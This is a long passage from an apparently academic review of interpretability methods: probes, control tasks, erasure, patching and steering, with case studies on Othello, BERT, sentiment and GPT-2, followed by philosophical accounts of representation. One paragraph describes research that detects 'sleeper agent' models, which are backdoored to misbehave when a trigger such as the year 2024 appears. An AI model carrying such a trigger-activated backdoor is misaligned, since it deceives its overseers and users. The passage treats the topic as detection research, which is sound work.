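A weakness of this method is that the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags in one layer and, by subtraction, 65.2% in the other. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to control tasks for this reason. Its own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a result, but it doesn't prove that a layer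 lacks grammatical information, because a layer can carry both a word's identity and its grammar.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and colleagues recommended the most complex probe, since it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. Those who care about how accessible the information is prefer simple probes. As a compromise, Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 to count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. A thousand random yes-or-no labels take about 1,000 bits. Labels that a probe can predict take fewer, but the reduction is smaller if the probe is complicated or needs many examples.

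A mapping can be too powerful for its success to show what a network computes. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of the researcher's choice.

### Properties the network does not need

Even a selective probe may find a property that is irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with training sets in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property. If all the sentences are in the past tense, for instance, distinguishing past from present doesn't help a model do its task. Probes could still learn to predict such properties from the trained models' activations. This is probably because training doesn't push a network to discard everything it doesn't need, so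 much of the information in the input remains in the activations.

Belinkov reports that several groups trained probes on networks with random weights and could still decode a good deal of information about the input. A probe's accuracy on a trained network therefore means little until we compare it with the accuracy of a probe on an untrained copy.

Sparse autoencoders need the same comparison. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied them to transformers with random weights. The autoencoders still produced interpretable units, and automated scores like those researchers use to test labels did not distinguish the random transformers from the trained ones.

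This can happen because text has structure before any network processes it. Even in a random transformer, every "the" starts from the same vector, so an autoencoder can easily learn a unit for "the", and a language model can easily label it. The result undermines the common argument that a unit with a clear label must reflect something the network learned. But a unit that responds to both the English and Chinese names of the Golden Gate Bridge is better evidence of learning than a unit for one word, because random weights give no reason for the two names to have similar vectors.

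Belinkov cites mixed evidence on whether a network is more likely to use a property that is easier to decode. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that the more easily a property could be extracted, the more a model's predictions agreed with it. But Tamkin and colleagues found in 2020 that the features on which probes did best were not the ones that mattered most in further training on the same task.

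### The Othello model

Most of these difficulties arise together in a small transformer that predicts moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of tiles, such as "F5, D6, C3", not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers left every game with one of the four opening moves out of the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the model had not just memorised games.

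Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The table shows the range of the probes' accuracies over the eight layers, calculated from the reported error rates.

| Probe | Network with random weights | Trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 71–73% | 77–80% |
| MLP | 74–75% | 89–98% |

A linear probe decodes the board only slightly more accurately from the trained network than from the random one, but with an MLP probe the difference is large. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

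Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how this inference could fail. A probe might learn the rules of Othello from its own training data, extract only the list of moves from the activations, and compute the board from them. Results from the random network make this unlikely. Its activations also carry information about the moves, but an MLP probe of the same design got only about 75% of the tiles right there, so training must have made the board more accessible.

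*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move.

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 62.2–75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | 63.4–98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 90.9–99.6% |

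They also report 34 to 37% accuracy for linear probes on a random network. Always answering "empty" would do better, since about 47% of tiles are empty over a whole game, so Li and colleagues' figures are the more useful baseline.

The colour of a disc is an XOR of whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. About 47% of tiles are empty, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others at random would get about 47% + 26.5% = 73.5% of the tiles right. The best linear score for black and white was 75%, which suggests that the linear probes picked up little information about colour.

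"Mine" and "yours" are also the natural labels for this network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that the model has to predict moves for black and white alternately, and that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own. Linear probes with these labels worked even on a single-layer Othello model.

Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these directions. In 1,000 positions, they changed the owner of one disc by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the stream. They took the model's N most likely moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

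| Change to the board | No edit | Adding a direction | Li and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disc changes owner | 2.72 errors | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Tile becomes empty | 2.73 errors | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Li and colleagues' method adjusts the activations in many small steps until an MLP probe's output matches the new board. Adding one fixed vector in each layer worked at least as well. The model therefore meets both of Lee and colleagues' conditions for "mine" and "yours".

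Even so, the board representation may explain only part of how the model chooses its moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could decode the full board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler methods for late positions, when most empty tiles are legal moves. Edits to the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the model probably uses several methods in parallel.

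This case is a reason to be cautious about negative probing results in general. The linear probe for black and white failed because it tested for the wrong property, and Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. They also give a harder example, a hypothetical network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the neuron itself gives no reason to prefer either description.

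A linear probe can also fail because decoding the property requires a non-linear probe. Lee and colleagues cite White and colleagues, who in 2021 recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones. So low accuracy is weak evidence that a property is absent, unless the researcher has also tried other probes and other ways of defining the property.

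### Probes on recent language models

Control tasks with random tags suit properties of single words, and Belinkov found it unclear how to extend them to other properties. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to do so, using the activation vectors that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B produce while reasoning step by step. Only some of these vectors can be successfully patched into another run, and the probes predict which ones.

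Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far the reasoning has got. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. Shuffling preserves the success rate at each position but breaks the link between a label and its vector. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The probes must be detecting something besides position, although the control doesn't identify what it is.

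Other recent work sets a lower standard. According to Lee and colleagues, Reizinger and colleagues tested in 2025 whether linear decoders did significantly better than chance at predicting properties such as an object's size or position from the second-to-last layer of two vision models. With 10,000 balanced yes-or-no examples, a decoder with 52% accuracy would pass such a test, though it would be far from achieving a small $\varepsilon$.

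High accuracy can be just as hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues probed "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appears in the prompt. They gave the model questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and took the difference between the average activations as a direction. These examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour, yet the dot product of the model's activations with this direction distinguished prompts that set off the behaviour from those that didn't, with an AUROC above 0.99.

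The probe could succeed even if the model does not represent its own behaviour as dangerous. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that prompts with and without the trigger lie so far apart in activation space that many directions separate them. This hardly matters to someone who only wants to detect dangerous behaviour, as long as real cases resemble the test cases. But if an unrelated direction would have worked as well, the probe's success is no evidence that its direction has anything to do with danger.

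## How to test whether the model uses a feature

To test whether a network uses a property that a probe can decode, researchers change the activation vector while the network runs and measure how the output changes. They can erase a direction, patch in its value from another input, or steer along it. All three methods add a multiple of one vector to the activations, but they differ in the multiple they add and in what a positive result shows.

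### Erasing, patching and steering

Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, so that $v \cdot x$ is the value of the activation vector $x$ along it. Erasing the direction sets this value to zero:

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v .$$

Patching replaces it with the value from the activation vector $z$ of another input:

$$x' = x + (v \cdot z - v \cdot x)\,v .$$

Steering adds $\alpha v$ regardless of the original value. The table shows all three interventions on the vector (2, −1, 3), whose value along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 3.6.

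| Change | Multiple of $v$ added | New vector | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erase | −3.6 | (−0.16, −1, 0.12) | 0 |
| Patch in a value of 1 | −2.6 | (0.44, −1, 0.92) | 1 |
| Steer with $\alpha = 5$ | 5 | (5, −1, 7) | 8.6 |

If erasing a direction makes the output worse than erasing random directions does, that is evidence that the network was relying on something along it. The comparison is needed because almost any large disturbance can make the output worse. Erasing a direction sets the value along it to zero, which may be unusual. If French texts have values around 10 and other texts around 6, zero matches neither group. Many researchers therefore use the average instead, here about 8.

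Patching tests a more specific prediction, because the output should change to suit the input that the patched activations came from. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with some activations taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", those activations matter for recalling where a landmark is. The network also produces the patched values itself when it runs on an ordinary input.

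Steering shows how later components respond to a direction. It can change the output even if the network itself never varies its activations along that direction, so it is the weakest evidence that the network uses the feature.

Joshi and colleagues point out that any such result supports a claim only about the conditions tested. For instance, a change that makes a model refuse more requests might not work on new kinds of prompts designed to get around refusals.

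### Removing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT relies on the grammatical properties that probes can decode from it. Erasing one direction is rarely enough, because a new probe can often decode the same property from another direction. They therefore trained a linear probe, erased its directions, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.

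"Amnesic Probing" removed each property it tested from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. BERT was right about 94% of the time before the removal. As a control, the paper also removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions erased | Word accuracy afterwards | After erasing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
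| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could decode where phrases start and end far better than chance, yet removing this information didn't hurt BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal is about −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. But with six properties, only a very strong correlation would be detectable, and Elazar and colleagues concede that the damage is hard to compare across properties when the number of erased directions differs so much. The result for phrase boundaries doesn't depend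 on that comparison. It is also unusually easy to interpret for a negative result, because the information was removed at the last layer, which is followed only by the word-prediction step, so no later layer could have rebuilt it.

However, the input included the word that BERT had to predict, so the task was little more than copying. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed anything. Removing information about where phrases start and end then lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points respectively, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. In this version, the phrase boundaries mattered most in the middle layers. BERT therefore seems to make some use of them, but at an earlier stage and for a harder task.

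The large effects need just as much care to interpret. BERT's activation vectors have 768 dimensions, so erasing 738 directions leaves only 30, whichever directions are erased. The fall to 7.1% is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

The evidence that BERT uses the 12 parts of speech is much stronger. Erasing them lowered accuracy far more than erasing random directions, and accuracy recovered fully when Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct parts of speech as extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. For grammatical relations, the same procedure restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the erasure must have removed other useful information too. The errors after erasing parts of speech also fit the loss of that information. With the word hidden, accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced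 "and" with "rotate" in one sentence and "of" with "say" in another.

### The sentiment direction

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied a single direction that distinguishes positive from negative text. They derived it from short artificial film reviews using five methods, including the difference of means and a linear probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99.

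"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" tested whether Pythia 2.8B uses a sentiment direction when it classifies real one-sentence film reviews as positive or negative. The test included only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy began at 100%. Erasing the sentiment direction at every token and in every layer reduced accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Erasing random directions changed the result by less than 1%.

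Much of the loss came from commas. When Tigges and colleagues erased the sentiment direction only there, accuracy fell by 18 points, which is 36% of the accuracy above chance. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so attention heads must have copied the information there from earlier words. Replacing the entire activation vector at each comma with the average for commas lowered accuracy by only slightly more, 19 points. Almost everything this task needs from the commas therefore seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

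They saw the same pattern with patching. In one set of prompts, a character loves or hates parties, receives an invitation to a gala, and "feels very" either excited or nervous. The researchers patched values from a story with the opposite preference into the attention heads, without changing how much each head attended to each token. Patching the whole phrase "John hates parties," reduced the difference between the two answers' scores by 75%. Patching only the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and patching only the comma reduced it by 37%.

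They also compared patching full stops with patching the phrases before them. Patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases when no extra text followed the phrases, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens were added. These patches replaced all of a head's values, not only the component along one direction, so they show where the model stores the information but not in what form.

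A further experiment in Pythia 1.4B patched activations only along a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. This reversed the model's answer on all the artificial reviews and 53.5% of the real ones, while a random direction reversed 0.6% of the real ones. The success on the artificial reviews is partly a result of how DAS chooses the direction, so the real reviews are the better test. The difference-of-means direction reversed only 17.4% of answers on the real reviews.

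There is good evidence that these models use the sentiment direction, but it doesn't account for all of their accuracy, which stayed above chance after the direction was erased. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction could split into more specific sentiment features. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) explores this possibility by comparing positive and negative descriptions of the same event across different uses of sentiment.

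### When steering misleads or fails

Steering can push activations to values they never normally have. Suppose a feature's value stays between 0 and 5 on ordinary text, and a neuron takes that value as input with a bias of −6, so the neuron is never active. If a researcher adds 5 to a value of 4, the neuron outputs 3 and may change what the model writes. The experiment has revealed a connection that exists in the weights but does not affect the model's normal behaviour.

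This concern applies to many striking demonstrations, such as forcing the Golden Gate Bridge unit to ten times its highest value. Tigges and colleagues shared it when they steered a film review from positive to negative. They trusted the result partly because the text changed gradually as they increased the steering strength, and partly because patching had already produced a similar result.

Steering can also fail when the model represents the property. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering vectors for these behaviours often worked on average but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some questions.

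To make each steering vector, Braun used pairs of prompts in which one showed the behaviour and the other did not, subtracted one activation vector from the other in each pair, and averaged the differences. Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions. It was also more reliable when the examples with and without the behaviour were further apart along the steering direction.

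A small example shows why agreement between the differences matters. If the differences for three pairs are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), their average is (0.47, 0.27), which has a dot product of 0.47 with each of the first two and −0.07 with the third. If later components read the behaviour in each input along that input's difference, steering with the average strengthens the behaviour on the first two inputs and slightly weakens it on the third.

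Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational, so something else might cause both the disagreement and the failures. Still, a failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a property, because the researcher may just have a poor vector for it. A successful experiment doesn't identify a unique direction either, since Braun made vectors from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

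### Patching that activates a dormant pathway

Patching keeps the value along the chosen direction within its normal range, but it can still produce an activation vector that the network would never produce on its own. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can make it look as if the model uses a direction when it doesn't.

Take a layer with two numbers. The first is 1 for French texts and −1 for English texts, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0, although later components would respond to it if it changed. What they receive from the layer is

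$$y = (0, 1) \cdot x ,$$

which is 0 for every text. The layer therefore has no influence on how the model treats French.

Now patch from a French text, (1, 0), into an English one, (−1, 0), along the diagonal $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The values along $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 times $v$, which is (1, 1):

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The output $y$ rises from 0 to 1. Patching the other way gives (0, −1), and $y$ falls to −1. The diagonal appears to control the language because it combines two axes, one that varies with the language but has no effect and one that affects the output but never varies.

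| Patch from French into English | New vector | $y$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First axis only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second axis only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal | (0, 1) | 1 |

The table also suggests two checks. The first is to patch the whole vector. That has no effect here, so it is suspicious that patching a part of it does. The second is to remove from $v$ the component that the later weights map to zero, scale the rest to length 1, and patch along the result. In this example only the second axis is left, and the effect disappears.

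Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small. The model is given a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues had earlier found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that output whether to avoid the first or the second name. Heads in later layers use this output to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 hardly contributes.

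Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a name-position direction among this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in score over the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average after the patch.

| Place | Whole vector | Learned direction | Direction without the part that readers ignore |
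| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP neurons | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

The learned direction in the residual stream passes both checks, but the one in the MLP fails them. An MLP layer can contain many such misleading directions because this one has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions. At least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space therefore have no effect on anything later. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

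In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these cases as facts about the geometry of activations that an interpretability method ought to find. They also doubt that the MLP direction was a success, since patching it changed GPT-2's answer on only 4.2% of sentences. The score difference can shrink by a large percentage without changing the answer, as when the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and its lead over the wrong name halves.

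That objection is fair in general but weaker in this case. The model initially favored the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, so a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference lowers those odds to roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the model's answer.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for ignored parts rejects good directions. Their example is a network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper that turns an input $x$ into $(x, 0, x)$ and reads the result with the weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is $x$. The third number carries the signal. Removing the part that the weights ignore changes the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that patching along this new direction has only 20% of the original effect.

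This figure comes from leaving the new direction at its reduced length. When it is scaled to length 1, as patching requires, it has the full effect. But the misleading direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) leads to the same scaled direction and also passes, so the check's error in this network is accepting a bad direction, not rejecting a good one. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction between good and bad directions is artificial here anyway, because rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction take the role of the third number.

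The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment and also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names. Neither group thinks that a successful patch by itself shows where a model normally carries a property. Wu and colleagues also ask researchers to train directions on many examples and test them on new ones. Makelov and colleagues did this for the names, but not in a second experiment on single pairs of facts.

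### Correlated properties and backup components

Erasing the direction that a probe finds for a property can change the model's output even if the model doesn't use that property. Suppose again that all the French texts in the data are recipes and none of the others are, and that a layer represents "in French" along (1, 0) and "is a recipe" along (0, 1). The French texts have the vector (4, 4) and the others have (0, 0), so a probe for French may well find the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). Erasing that direction turns (4, 4) into (0, 0). A neuron whose input is only the "is a recipe" component now receives 0 instead of 4, and the output changes although nothing in the network depends on the language.

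Giving the correct labels back, as Elazar and colleagues did, helps detect this problem only if the labels don't also reveal the other property. In this example they do, because every French text is a recipe. The only real remedy is data in which the two properties vary separately.

The opposite error can happen if another component takes over. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, who found later components in language models that are normally inactive but become active when researchers remove another component. Suppose that two places in a network hold the same value, $f = g = 4$, and that

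$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(f), \qquad n_2 = \text{ReLU}(g - n_1).$$

The output is $n_1 + n_2$. Normally $n_1$ is 4 and $n_2$ is 0, so the output comes entirely from $f$. If a researcher erases $f$, $n_1$ falls to 0, $n_2$ rises to 4, and the output stays at 4. Patching a value of 1 into $f$ also leaves the output at 4. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network doesn't use $f$.

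Holding $n_2$ at its normal value during the experiment, or changing $f$ and $g$ together, would reveal the dependence. Tigges and colleagues mention this kind of self-repair as one possible reason their interventions didn't account for all the models' performance.

Later layers can also recover information that linear erasure misses. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Linear erasure leaves non-linear traces, and the next layer's neurons can make these linearly decodable again, just as a layer of neurons can make the XOR of two inputs linearly decodable.

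### Matching a network to an algorithm

Some researchers make the larger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. To test it, they define a map from the activations to the algorithm's variables and then patch the activations. If changing a variable in the algorithm always leads to the same output as changing the corresponding part of the activations, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. The map is usually linear, as in DAS, but the definition doesn't require this.

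Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the map, and under assumptions that they consider reasonable, any neural network matches any algorithm. A toy case makes this less surprising. Suppose that a network gives each of four texts an arbitrary number and looks up the right answer from it:

| Text | Network's number | Answer |
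| --- | --- | --- |
| English statement | 1 | No |
| English question | 2 | Yes |
| French statement | 3 | Yes |
| French question | 4 | No |

The proposed algorithm determines whether the text is French and whether it is a question, then answers "yes" if exactly one is true. A non-linear map can list which number goes with each pair of answers. To change "French" to "English" for a French question, the researcher looks up 2, the number for an English question, and puts it into the network. The network answers "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Every such test succeeds, even though all the information about which texts are French is in the researcher's list.

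Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they will miss features that a network stores in another form, such as the onion representation. If they drop the restriction, they have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Probing involves the same trade-off, and replacing the probe with an intervention doesn't remove it.

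As with linear probes, the best reason to prefer linear maps is that they find what the next layer could read directly. This reason applies to features that a network passes from one component to the next, but not to every variable in an algorithm that runs over many layers.

### Which tests support "used"

The evidence that GPT-2 uses the name-position direction in its residual stream is unusually complete. The direction clearly separates sentences in which the repeated name comes first from those in which it comes second. Patching along this direction changed the model's answer on 74.8% of sentences with new names and wording, and patching the whole vector had a similar effect on the scores.

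Makelov and colleagues could also follow the signal from the components that write it to the ones that read it. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of this information write along this direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the names is about 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

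This suggests a standard for saying that a network uses a property at a particular place for a particular behaviour. Erasing the property there must damage the behaviour clearly more than erasing the same number of random directions, and patching in the property's value from other inputs must change the output to match. Both results must hold on new inputs where the property varies independently of the properties it usually occurs with. The patch must also still work after removing any part of it that later weights map to zero. Evidence about which components write and read the direction makes the case much stronger, especially if researchers found the direction by optimising its effect on the output.

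Patching is the more informative part of this standard because it must change the output in a particular way. Erasure tests whether the behaviour suffers without the property. If patching works but erasure doesn't harm the behaviour, the network may have a backup, and the researcher should repeat the erasure with later components held fixed. If neither has an effect at one place, the network may still use the property elsewhere, as BERT seems to do with phrase boundaries.

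By this standard, the edits to the Othello model's board representation and to Mistral's weekday circle are good evidence of use, because the models' answers followed the edited values. For French in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *CLaS-Bench* shows with probes and steering vectors that the language can be decoded and that the model responds to a French direction. Erasure and patching would be needed to determine whether the model relies on this direction when it chooses a language by itself.

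## When a feature counts as a representation

Erasing and patching activations can show that a network uses a property that a probe can decode. Many philosophers think that an internal state represents the property only if it can also be wrong about it. A fuel gauge can be wrong, for example by reading "half full" when the tank is empty. A stalled engine also carries information about the fuel, which a mechanic can use, but the engine can't be right or wrong about the fuel.

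### Harding's three criteria

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), gives three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation vector to misrepresent the property. Many philosophical accounts share these criteria, and Harding doesn't present them as a complete theory. Her main contribution is to turn each one into an experiment.

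For information, the experiment is a probe tested on new inputs. The probe's average loss also sets a minimum for how much information the activations carry. Let $H(y)$ be the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and $L$ the probe's average cross-entropy loss (a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability), both in bits. Then

$$I(y; x) \ge H(y) - L .$$

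If a yes-or-no property is true of half the inputs, its entropy $H(y)$ is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property.

To test whether the network uses information about the property, the researcher changes an activation vector so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties keep their predictions. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the loss. The change can be small: lowering a probe's probability for "noun" from 99% to 80% raises its uncertainty from 0.08 to 0.72 bits. However, it has to affect every probe that might plausibly decode the property as later layers do, because nobody knows which one does. Harding suggests considering only linear probes that are no larger than necessary.

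She gives a reviewer's example of what it means for the loss to fit. A model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the model has lost the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50%. A change to 99% "was" and 1% "were" might also make the output worse, but the model would still put 99% of the probability on a singular verb.

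The repeated erasure in "Amnesic Probing" only approximates this test, because nothing in the procedure protects other properties that probes read along overlapping directions.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT, after further training to judge grammar, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation is that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, without disturbing other properties. If the explanation is right, the model should become more likely to accept the sentence. Misrepresentation differs from having no representation, in which case the activations would carry no information about parts of speech.

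### Yetman's objections

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees with much of this but drops the third criterion. On his account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can use that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances.

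He objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and between any other two points in the city. If the map represented the streets only relative to one route, it would explain much less.

However, experiments on language models give some support to Harding's caution. In one experiment, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's activations changed which author the model named but not the language it used to continue the passage. Someone who had tested only the first task would have predicted the second result wrongly. Testing a feature on several tasks, and stating which ones the model uses it for, would meet both concerns.

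Yetman also denies that researchers need to show that error is possible, because a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself. Someone with an accurate map will reliably get lost if they line up its compass the wrong way round, and a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do fine on them.

Harding's experiment gives the right result for the reversed compass. Nothing on the map is wrong, so correcting it would not help, and the experiment would show that the fault lies elsewhere. In the highway driver's case, the side streets on the map are wrong, but the driver never uses them. Correcting them would not improve the journey, so the experiment would not detect the error. A successful repair is therefore good evidence of misrepresentation, but an unsuccessful one doesn't show that the state was accurate.

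Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false, since nobody can know something untrue. This point seems weaker, because the internal state that holds a piece of knowledge could have been false, and people would then have called it a mistaken belief.

### Different notions for different aims

People disagree partly because they use the word "representation" for different purposes. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four aspects of a representation: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, its format is usable, and the system actually uses it.

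A brain or neural network can contain information that isn't useful, isn't easy to decode, or isn't used. When a rat is looking for food in a maze, the texture of the walls may be easy to decode from its brain but useless unless the rat decides to climb out. An object's identity is useful, and the signals from the retina contain it, but the brain has to process those signals further before a linear decoder could read the identity from them. BERT's last layer contains phrase boundaries in a usable format, but the model hardly uses them to copy a word.

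Baker and colleagues sort existing work into three levels, according to whether a representation only has to carry information, must also be useful or usable, or must actually be used. The appropriate level depends on the aim. Someone studying how compactly a network encodes its inputs can call any function of the input a representation. Someone designing a device that moves a robotic arm in response to brain signals needs information in a usable format, even if the brain itself doesn't use it. Explaining why a network gave a particular answer requires knowing which information the network used.

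Baker and colleagues don't recommend one level over the others, and they say they may not agree on a single concept themselves. Their scheme resolves disputes where one researcher means "decodable" and another means "used", but it doesn't determine what a state represents once everyone agrees that the network uses it.

### Faces and sockets

People often see faces in electrical sockets. Baker and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a brain area responds to sockets exactly as it responds to faces, although the responses differed in the study they draw on. Would the signal then represent faces and misrepresent sockets, or would it correctly represent both as "face or socket"?

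If a state represents whatever it correlates with, the signal represents faces-or-sockets. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 images show faces, 10 show sockets and the rest show neither, and that the signal is active on the 110 images with a face or a socket. "Face" is true of 91% of those 110 images, and "face or socket" is true of all of them. Any other error could be explained away in the same way, by adding the object that caused it to the list. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it is a strong reason to think that correlation alone can't determine content.

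Another approach is to ask what the signal is for. If its function is to find other people, it represents faces, and its response to a socket is a mistake. The function might come from evolution, learning or the task a researcher wants to explain. For neural networks, training is an obvious source, but Harding points out that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and that people use them for tasks they weren't trained on.

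Even when we know what a feature does, we may not know what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small, dark, moving spots and makes the frog snap at prey. Baker and colleagues report that researchers still debate whether to describe what the frog represents as prey or as something else. Snapping at dark spots feeds the frog as long as most of the spots are insects, so the frog's success doesn't favour either description.

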